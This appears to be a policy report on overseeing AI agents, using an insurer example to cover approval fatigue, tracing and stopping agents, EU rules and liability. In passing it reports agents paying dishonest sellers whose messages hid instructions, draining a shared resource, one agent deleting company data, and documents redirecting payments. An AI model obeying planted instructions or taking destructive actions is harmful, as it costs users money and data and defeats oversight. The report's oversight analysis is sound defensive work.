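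### Remedies

The simplest way to reduce approval fatigue is to send people fewer requests. Anthropic's experiment gives this some support, since testers caught more early in a session than later. The company also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Fewer requests also give people less practice, which may worsen deskilling. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

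To counter automation bias, the supervisor can write down her own judgement before she sees the agent's, so that the agent's doesn't influence hers. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which measures that make people think before accepting an AI system's answer reduced overreliance. But people may like systems with such measures less, which gives developers competing for users a reason to leave them out.

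Doing this for every claim would lose the insurer most of the time the agent saves. But the supervisor could do it for 20 of the 300 claims she samples each month, which would take five hours at 15 minutes each. She would keep some practice at valuing claims, and the insurer would get 20 independent valuations to compare with the agent's.

Planting errors tests whether a supervisor is still catching mistakes. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The insurer could insert a false invoice into one request in 50 and make sure that the software never pays it. A supervisor who answers 100 requests a day would then face two tests a day. A few planted errors can reveal that she has stopped reading, but detecting a gradual decline takes many more. If her detection rate fell from 60% to 40%, the insurer would need about 95 planted errors from before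 the fall and 95 from after it to distinguish the change from chance, which means roughly ten weeks of data for each period.

Planting errors to test the supervisor also changes her job. If 1% of real payments are wrong, a false invoice in every 50 requests triples the number of mistakes she sees. She may then be more alert than usual, and the test would overestimate her normal detection rate. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made operators perform worse, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Telling the supervisor about each planted error as soon as she has answered should reduce this loss of trust, because she won't blame the agent for the error.

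Rotation moves people between supervising and other work, or between supervisors' desks, before their attention fades. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it along with compulsory breaks, drawing on research on rest and on boredom among operators of unmanned vehicles. Rotation makes sense as a remedy for approval fatigue, but they report no trial of it with people who supervise AI agents. An experiment like Anthropic's could test the idea fairly easily by giving some testers a break after 40 requests and seeing whether their detection rate returns to 17%.

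Regular work without AI is the obvious remedy for deskilling, but it may not be enough. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. In the Polish colonoscopy study, 47% of colonoscopies after the AI arrived still took place without it, which is far more unassisted practice than most companies would allow. If the AI did cause the decline, alternating between assisted and unassisted days didn't prevent it. Longer periods without AI might work better, and the Norwegian results would suggest so if the effect is temporary, but nobody has compared the two schedules.

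The programming trial suggests a more specific rule for new staff. A trainee in the claims department could value her first few hundred claims herself and use AI only for questions such as why a price table treats fitted carpets differently from rugs. This remedy has stronger evidence than most of the others, although the evidence comes from one short trial in another profession.

### Measuring the supervisor

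A company can't use the approval rate to tell which remedy it needs. It should combine several measures of the supervisor's work, because each can mislead if used alone.

| What to measure | How the insurer could do it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | Count the planted errors she stops | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Quality of intervention | Have a colleague check her corrections and refusals | The colleague may share her blind spots |
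| Time | Compare minutes per review with the complexity of the claim | She may be faster because she is more skilled |
| Workload | Count requests per hour and since her last break | Ten hard claims can be more tiring than fifty easy ones |
| Recovery | Time how long she takes to put a failure right | A drill is calmer than a real flood |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for supervisors who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. If the average review at the insurer falls from five minutes to two and the supervisor still catches 60% of planted errors, she has probably become more efficient. If her catch rate has dropped to 30%, she has probably stopped opening the invoices.

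The score should reflect the quality of a supervisor's interventions as well as the errors she detects, because she could stop every planted error by refusing every payment. She would be tempted to do this if her bonus depended on the score. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. They also want companies to remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. It would be unfair to penalise a supervisor for missing errors when her manager has given her two minutes per claim.

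Companies are probably most likely to neglect measuring recovery, because they can do so only by interrupting work that is going well. The insurer could switch off the valuation agent for one morning every few months and measure how long the staff take to value claims correctly without it. That should include the time they need to find out where each claim stands. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to stop a faulty agent during a flood won't have that time, and if her department can't value claims without the agent, she will be reluctant to stop it.

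## Tracing and stopping agents that act across organisations

In a motor claim, an insurer's agents might take a crash report from an assistant on the customer's phone, agree a price with a garage's agent and pay through a bank's agent. No single supervisor sees the whole chain, because the head of claims can read only her own department's records and the garage's owner can read only his. The insurer can switch off its own valuation agent if it accepts the delay, but it can't switch off the garage's agent.

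The result can be harmful even when every agent in the chain follows its instructions. Suppose the insurer's valuation agent accepts any repair estimate up to 10% above last month's average, and the garages set their agents to quote 8% above that average because the insurer always pays it. The average then rises by 8% a month, and after ten months a £1,000 repair costs about £2,160. Drivers pay for the increase through their premiums, but a supervisor who checks any one estimate will find it close to normal.

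Something similar happened at German petrol stations with much simpler software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, cites a study of stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate.

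Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the rules that bind the agents. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations run agents under a shared agreement, as an insurer and its approved garages could. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common rules. Companies can easily misjudge which situation they are in. For example, an insurer that built its intake agent for human customers is already dealing with outside agents if some customers have an AI assistant fill in the form.

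### An artificial market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace*, to see how agents trade with one another. It had 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent had a request, such as a meal with particular dishes, and had to search for businesses, exchange messages with them and pay one. The researchers measured how much value the customers got for their money.

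The best models came close to the ideal result when the search gave them good options, but did worse as the number of options grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. Some models also sent all their payments to dishonest businesses that hid instructions in their messages.

The customers and businesses were invented, and newer models may choose more carefully. The preference for speed is still worrying because, if the insurer's agent favoured the first garage to reply, a garage where a mechanic checks each quote would lose work to one that had dropped that check.

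Agents can also ruin a shared resource. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models draw on a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it by taking less.

### Whose agent is it?

To trace a harmful action, people first need to know whose agent took it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching identifiers to agents' messages and transactions to show that an AI agent is involved, and perhaps which one. An identifier can link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. When a garage's agent asks for £900, the insurer could check who runs it and whether it is authorised to agree prices.

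An agent's identifier helps with accountability only if somebody has linked it to a legally responsible person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this link identity binding and compare it to a car's number plate. A trusted intermediary could keep the responsible party's name private and release it only when somebody needs it, for example to bring a legal claim.

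This works only if the company running the agent attaches the identifier, the intermediary verifies the owner, and banks and websites refuse agents without an identifier, at least for risky transactions. The intermediary's records could leak, and less anonymity may deter whistleblowers. Attackers could use identifiers to find agents worth attacking. The insurer could also lose money, since garages that recognise its agent can tell each other the highest price it accepts.

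Few developers make their agents easy to identify. For 21 of the 30 products in the latest AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the product discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven had stable, published names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections, which makes their visits look human.

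Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let websites confirm where they came from. Even this signature identifies the product, not the customer who gave the instruction.

Developers have a reason not to identify their agents, because websites can block agents they recognise. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet browser, which did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant.

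Investigators may be able to trace some agents that carry no identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a "canary", a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it. The vendor that runs the agent can then search for the canary and find the account responsible. Canaries that depend on particular words worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. Others depend on meaning, so they survive paraphrasing. An owner who tries to filter these out makes the agent worse at its task.

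This method requires no advance registration, and the owner stays anonymous until there is a reason to search. But it works only if the vendor cooperates and has records to search, so it won't help with a model that somebody runs on their own computer.

### Following a request through several companies

An identifier shows whom to ask about an action, but investigators need logs to find out what led to it. Suppose a customer's assistant reports a damaged car door. The insurer's repair agent starts a sub-agent to find a garage, the garage's agent orders a door, and a supplier's agent sends the wrong one. To follow the request, an investigator needs each log entry to include the claim number and the identifiers of the agent that acted and the agent that instructed it.

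The assistant's provider, the insurer, the garage and the supplier each hold part of this chain. If each has a usable record 95% of the time, and the gaps are independent, the chain is complete only 81% of the time. With ten organisations, the figure is 60%.

Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. The signature doesn't prove that the record is true, but the organisation can't later replace the record without being noticed.

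Even with a perfect log, investigators may not find a single culprit. In the repair-price case, the log would show hundreds of ordinary quotes, none of which caused the increase alone. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide in advance who answers for a process, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive action.

Shared logs also expose sensitive information. The insurer's records may include a customer's injuries and bank details, while the garage's could reveal its suppliers and profit margins. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how many records an investigator can see and how much detail each contains. A regulator studying repair prices may need only totals, and would have to show a compelling need before seeing a named customer's file.

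Deciding how long to keep logs is harder. Some harms appear long after an agent has finished, but AI providers attract business customers by promising not to keep records. Chan and colleagues note that Google's "no-logging" option still kept records for 72 hours. If the customer discovered the wrong door a week later, an investigator relying on such a provider would find no records.

The customer needs much less than the investigator. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected person may need only a record of the action that involved her, the authority the agent claimed, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the mistake corrected. Only one of the 63 public documents they examined clearly described how to challenge an agent's action.

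### Registers and incident reports

A register lists agents before anything goes wrong. It could record each agent's identifier, owner and tasks, and the person who can stop it. An insurer can fairly easily keep such a list of its own agents. A register shared between companies needs somebody to run it, owners who keep their entries up to date, and banks and other businesses that consult it.

Registers are only as reliable as the checks on their entries. Reid and colleagues report that investigators of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A dishonest garage could register fifty agents and have them recommend it to the insurer's agent, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Linking every agent to a verified principal would expose the attack but would again require collecting people's identities.

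A public register would also show competitors which jobs a company has automated. One compromise is to require entries only for risky uses, such as moving money, and to keep some details confidential.

The AI Agent Index is only a partial substitute because it lists products, not the individual agents that companies have deployed. It also shows how much developers leave out when disclosure is voluntary. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 products and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 products, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories, and the products from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in only one.

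A developer with an empty entry may still have done testing. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. An insurer choosing a supplier would have to ask for the missing information and could make its purchase depend on the answers.

Incident reports can reveal problems that don't appear in registers and logs. A garage may notice harm that the insurer can't see, and when someone runs an agent on their own computer, the people and agents it deals with may be the only ones able to report it. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues propose letting agents as well as people file reports. Someone would then have to filter the reports, because agents could also produce many convincing false ones.

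Public incident databases mostly contain harms that have already become news. Reid and colleagues consider failures that companies catch internally more useful for governance, but companies fear that publishing them would damage their reputations. Chan and colleagues point to aviation's confidential reporting as a model. Under such a system, the insurer could warn others that its agent had misread a common booking message, without having to name itself or the customers involved. Confidentiality encourages learning but makes it harder to hold anyone to account, so serious harms probably need a separate, compulsory report.

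### A stop, step by step

Suppose the insurer's repair agent misreads "provisional" in garages' replies as a refusal and books each car into a second garage. By Friday afternoon it has booked 60 cars twice.

The insurer first has to detect the duplicate bookings. Each garage sees one ordinary booking, so none can recognise a duplicate. Software that compares bookings by claim number would catch them quickly. Without it, the insurer may not find out until a garage calls to say that a customer never arrived.

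The insurer should next halt new bookings, even before anyone knows the cause. It can do this in the software that passes bookings to the garages. It should also freeze the agent and preserve its records, because they show which bookings are still open. However, it may not be able to freeze that agent alone. Staufer and colleagues found that some business platforms only let the user stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which could interrupt flood payments as well.

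The insurer then revokes the agent's credentials, in case the agent can reach the garages another way. This works only if somebody checks the credentials again before each action. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who lowers a purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

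The open internet has no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the damage. If the repair agent makes one booking a minute, a one-hour credential could allow up to 60 more bookings after the insurer tries to revoke it, and a five-minute credential up to five. But with five-minute credentials, the agent would need a new one 288 times a day, and Reid and colleagues say that frequent reissuing doesn't work well for long-running agents.

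Any sub-agents may still be working. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that there was no way to tell when an agent had created one. Reid and colleagues recommend that a parent agent pass the shutdown order to its sub-agents, that each sub-agent expire after a fixed time, and that the platform cap their number. The insurer should copy the list of sub-agents before shutting down their parent. The insurer cannot stop the garages' agents, which may already be ordering parts, so it has to ask the garages to stop them.

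If its contracts include a cancellation period, the insurer may now be able to cancel 45 of the 60 duplicate bookings at no cost. The other 15 garages have already bought parts. All 60 garages have also received a customer's details. The insurer can ask them to delete the data but can't make sure that they do.

Compensation has to cover what nobody can undo, such as the unwanted parts and the days customers spent without a car. Chan and colleagues warn that making reversals too easy could make users careless about overseeing their agents, because whoever carries out the reversals bears the cost. They suggest offering reversals only to users who pay an insurance premium or part of the cost.

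### When stopping does harm

Stopping the repair agent can hurt people who had nothing to do with its mistake. Some cars are already in pieces when it stops, and the garages need its approval for additional work. Customers may lose their courtesy cars before their own are ready. If the agent handled 200 approvals a day and the staff can handle 50, the queue grows by 150 customers a day. Chan and colleagues warn that the risk of such cascading failures can make an agent difficult to stop.

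Stopping the sub-agents can cause harm too. If a sub-agent is stopped after cancelling a customer's booking at one garage but before confirming a booking at another, she is left with neither. Linked steps like these should either all take effect or all be undone.

The insurer therefore needs more than one way to stop the agent. To deal with the double bookings, it could refuse new bookings, let people approve work on cars already in the garage, and warn the garages about delays. But if the agent were sending money to a thief, the insurer would need to stop even the payments already under way. Someone has to decide in advance which failures justify an immediate halt.

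### Automatic pauses and the flash crash

Some failures happen too fast for people to follow these steps. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged, erasing roughly $1 trillion in market value, and largely recovered within about half an hour.

A joint report by two US financial regulators later that year traced much of the fall to a program selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts for an investment firm. The program sold at a rate of 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster. None of the programs had to malfunction for this loop to form. Economists still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the fall.

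An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. The pause gave buyers time to return but was too short for anyone to investigate.

Regulators then introduced a five-minute pause in trading for individual shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands later replaced this rule, and regulators also revised the market-wide halts. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 share index now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

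The pauses have side effects. On 24 August 2015, they interrupted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. With so many shares halted, traders struggled to value the funds that held them.

Reid and colleagues suggest similar circuit breakers for markets in which many agents act at once. The insurer and its garages could agree to suspend automatic acceptance whenever the average repair estimate rises by more than 10% within three months. If estimates rose by 8% a month, the pause would begin in the second month, when the £1,000 repair would cost £1,166. A person could then ask why estimates were rising.

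Stock markets publish their thresholds, but Reid and colleagues would keep the triggers secret when agents draw on a shared resource, so that the agents can't game them. Garages that knew the 10% rule for repair prices could game it too, by raising their quotes by 3% a month. They would never trigger the rule, but prices would rise by 43% in a year. A second limit on the annual increase would prevent this, even if everyone knew about it.

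Stock exchanges can impose a pause because trades pass through them and regulators back their rules. Agents on the open internet have no such central point or regulatory backing. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought platform operators together to arrange joint halts, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone else's business. The insurer can settle these matters by contract within its own repair network, including who may start a pause and who may end it.

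## Who is legally responsible for an agent's actions

The insurer and its garages can agree by contract who may pause their agents, but the contract doesn't settle what the insurer owes a customer or a regulator. The agents can't owe anything, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can own money or appear in court. Regulation sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong, and authorities can fine companies that don't comply. Liability determines who has to compensate whom afterwards. An insurer could follow every rule on oversight and still be liable for a wrong payment.

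### What the EU requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed duties on human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess applicants for life insurance. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses it.

The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026. The table applies the requirements to an agent that sets life-insurance premiums.

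| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Know that it often misreads foreign medical records |
| Monitor it and notice anomalies | See that applicants from abroad are paying more |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a fluent explanation may be wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Tell which medical entry raised a premium |
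| Override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it | Set the premium herself |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | Stop it without leaving applicants unsure whether they have cover |

The provider has to make all this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", a standard that is open to interpretation. Making people aware of automation bias is also a modest aim, since people who know about the bias can still miss errors. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, for example by face recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

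The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

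In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see a gap between the two articles. The provider must design oversight measures, but in their reading the deployer has no clear duty to implement complex ones. That may be too pessimistic, because Article 26 lets deployers decide how to use their own resources to carry out the measures the provider indicates, which suggests that lawmakers expected deployers to implement them. An insurer that ignored a clear instruction to have a person review every rejected applicant would probably be in breach. But if the provider asked only for "suitable oversight", a regulator would have little to enforce.

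### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

None of the agents in the insurer's claims department would be high-risk under the Act's insurance category. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that this category covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples, excludes claims management even for health insurance, because checking whether a claim is valid differs from assessing the risk of insuring a person. Article 14's human oversight requirement therefore doesn't apply when an agent rejects a family's claim for a flooded kitchen. The insurer's British office is outside the Act anyway, unless people in the EU use its systems' output.

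The insurer's personnel department might still have a high-risk system, because the Act's list includes AI used to manage employees. A system that evaluates how well supervisors review claims could qualify. The Act could then require human oversight of that system but not of the agents the supervisors oversee.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as employment and life insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

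Systems in use before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An insurer that installed a life-insurance agent in November 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years. However, suppliers often replace an agent's underlying model, and it isn't clear whether a new model would count as a significant change in design.

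### Where the duties fit agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to achieve over agents. Overseers have to follow what a system is doing and stop it in time, but agents can act faster than people can read. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data in nine seconds. An automatic stop would be fast enough, but somebody has to foresee what should trigger it.

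This objection is strongest if oversight means a person watching a screen. Article 14 also allows measures that the provider builds into the system, and requires them to suit the system's level of autonomy. Spending limits and overnight delays would seem to qualify, and both work however fast the agent acts. The 2026 amendments left the article's wording unchanged, so much depends on whether standards bodies and regulators accept such limits as a way of making oversight effective.

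Irreversible actions are harder to reconcile with the text. An overseer must be able to reverse an output and halt the system in a safe state, but an agent that has sent money to a thief has no safe state to return to. The provider could comply by keeping actions reversible for a while, for example by delaying them overnight. If an action can't wait, the overseer's decision is useful only before the agent acts.

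The provider assesses a system before selling it, but while working, an agent may start sub-agents that nobody has assessed individually. The stop button has to stop all of them. Providers must report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their system, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that this link is hard to find when harm results from interactions between a model, a tool and several agents.

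The Act's division of roles also becomes awkward when many firms adapt the same general system. Suppose a supplier sells an office agent to hundreds of companies, and the insurer sets it to assess life-insurance applicants. By changing the agent's purpose, the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duty to design it for oversight. Under the 2026 amendments, the original supplier must help by giving the insurer documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the insurer could have all of a provider's duties without the information to carry them out.

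The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, limit how far providers can rely on disclaimers. A general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. Stating the exclusion isn't enough if the same documents suggest that such uses are feasible.

The developer of the underlying model has separate duties. Twenty-four developers have signed a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, which calls for assessing the risk of losing control of a model. But Gardhouse and colleagues found that the code doesn't cover emergency stops or specific procedures for overseeing agents. The firm that builds an agent may therefore have to explain the underlying model to its customers without being able to inspect it.

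Providers mostly check their own compliance and don't need a regulator's approval before selling a system. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is high-risk. In 2023, before the EU had settled the law's final text, experts studied 106 uses of AI and couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. National authorities enforce most of the high-risk duties. The EU's AI Office takes over when one company makes both the model and the system, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates.

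### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

The Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026 for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It is separate from the Singapore Consensus, which is a research document. Following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

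The framework is more specific than the AI Act about how oversight should work. For instance, it recommends that software refuse an action when the human approver can't be reached. It advises companies to settle security, data protection and performance guarantees in their contracts with suppliers, and to limit what they use an agent for if the supplier won't provide enough information or control. It also suggests auditing human reviewers by how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them, but it is weak evidence by itself.

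One of its case studies is Dayos, a software company whose agent handles requests to its IT department. Dayos scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer approves it. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The insurer could sort its payments similarly, although the case study doesn't report how many mistakes the reviewers found.

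In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a programme on agents. According to *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST will produce voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. It also supports open protocols for agents and research on how to identify them. According to *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST began by asking the public for comments on agent security, identity and authorisation. These subjects matter to anyone who has to trace an agent, but the launch created no duty to supervise one.

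| | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | How can anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 for listed uses | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Mostly self-assessment, with logs, a public register and powers for authorities to investigate |
| Singapore's framework | No, though other laws still apply | Organisations that deploy agents | Internal audits, or terms that customers put in contracts |
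| NIST's initiative | No | Mainly companies and open-source groups that develop standards | Tests against standards, once these exist |

Voluntary guidance can still affect a court case, because a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what recognised guidance recommended. If most insurers hold payments overnight because a standard advises it, an insurer that doesn't will find its choice harder to defend.

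### Who pays for one wrong payment

Suppose a burst pipe ruins the carpet in a rented flat in England. The policy names both the landlord's account and the tenant's. The payment agent relies on a forged letter and sends the tenant £380 that the insurer owes the landlord. No person reviews the payment because it is under £400.

The insurer still owes the landlord £380, because paying somebody else doesn't fulfil its promise to him. It can demand the money back from the tenant, but it bears the loss if the tenant has disappeared. The insurer could not escape liability by arguing that an agent chose the account or that the forgery was convincing.

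A small Canadian case illustrates why blaming the software is unlikely to work. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

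In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information that somebody reasonably relies on) after its website chatbot misinformed a customer. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that customers had no reason to know that one part was more accurate than another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

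The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also gave only information, while the insurer's agent moved money. But the tribunal's reasoning applies at least as well to the payment, because the insurer used its own money to settle its own debt.

A harder case is an insurer's agent that promises a customer £5,000 when its mandate allows £400. Under the ordinary law of agency, a human representative who exceeds secret limits can still bind the company if the company made it appear that the representative had authority. Courts might reason similarly about software, in which case the insurer could owe the full £5,000 despite the mandate. Insurers should therefore tell customers about such limits.

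After paying the landlord, the insurer may try to recover its loss from the firm that built the agent. Its claim depends mostly on the contract, and is good if the firm promised that instructions hidden in documents couldn't redirect payments. But software contracts often cap the supplier's liability. Suppose the same weakness causes 300 wrong payments of £380, or £114,000 in total, and the contract caps damages at £50,000. The insurer bears at least £64,000 even if it wins.

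A claim against the model's developer would probably be harder. An insurer that bought the agent from another firm may have no contract with the developer. English courts seldom award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the person who lost money. The developer could also argue that deceptive documents are a well-known problem and that the builder should have put checks around the model. Every party can point to something that another should have done, as in Shavit and colleagues' example of the mistaken plane ticket.

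New EU rules on product liability, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injuries and damage to private property caused by defective software, but not purely financial losses like this one. In 2025 the Commission also abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability, so national law will decide most such disputes.

Suppliers can't assume that their customers will always be the ones held responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers. In July 2024, a US federal judge allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to it. "Agent" here is the legal term, and it referred to the company, not its software. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday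 had discriminated, and it may not apply to a payment dispute. But it shows that a supplier that takes over a customer's decisions can also take on some of the customer's legal duties.

The supervising employee never saw the £380 payment, so it would be hard to call her careless. If the sum had been £800 and she had approved it, the landlord would still claim against the insurer, which is legally responsible for its employees' work. The insurer could in principle then sue her, but she is more likely to lose her bonus or her job. The House of Lords allowed such a claim against a careless lorry driver in 1957, in *Lister v Romford Ice*, but liability insurers later agreed not to bring such claims in ordinary cases.

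### Blaming the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room indicator showed that the system had commanded a valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. It was stuck open, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and they received much of the blame. The supervisor who approves £800 because her screen reads "account matches policy" is in a similar situation. The message is true, since the tenant's account is on the policy, but she can't tell from it who should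 get the money.

A death in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US safety investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and the investigators named her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

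The driver shared the blame, so the case only partly fits Elish's argument. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job in which attention predictably fades, and had chosen to leave pedestrians little protection if the driver's attention lapsed. Punishing only the driver gives a company little reason to change those decisions.

Someone in particular should still be responsible. When an agent's work involves a model developer, a builder, an insurer and several of the insurer's departments, each may assume that another is checking. The landlord needs somebody who can correct the payment, and the staff need to know who can order a halt at six in the evening. A person who expects to answer for failures also has a reason to object to an unsafe launch. At the accounting firm PwC in Singapore, for example, a named owner answers for the responsible use of an agent system that drafts reports and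 for ensuring that people oversee it. Other teams answer for risk advice and for building and monitoring the system, according to IMDA.

Elish objects to holding people responsible for what they can't control, so her objection doesn't rule out making a named person responsible if that person has control. At the insurer, that should usually be the head of claims or someone more senior. British financial regulation already works roughly like this. Since 2018, insurers have had to record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If the company breaks the rules in one of those parts, regulators can act against its manager personally, but only if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

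To take such steps, she must be able to refuse to launch an agent, pause its payments without asking permission, and change its mandate. She needs to see the logs and original documents as well as the agent's summaries, and the contract with the supplier may have to give her that right. She also needs a budget for reviewers and protection from penalties when a justified pause delays payments.

The supervisor who approves individual payments needs enough time to check them. If 60 payments a day are above the limit and each takes five minutes, she needs five hours. The monthly sample of 300 approved claims adds about an hour and a quarter per working day, and the total just fits into a normal day. If a storm doubles the approvals, they alone take ten hours, so the insurer must add a reviewer, keep customers waiting or accept less careful checks. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for overseers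 but doesn't specify how many minutes or cases that means. Whoever sets the workload should answer for the mistakes that result from it.

The supervisor can still be responsible for her own work. It is fair to hold her to account if she has time to read the documents but approves payments without opening them. But a single missed error is poor evidence of carelessness if competent colleagues miss 40% of planted errors under the same conditions. The insurer should judge her by what those colleagues could have noticed on the same screen in the same five minutes.

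## Competition and the transfer of decisions to AI

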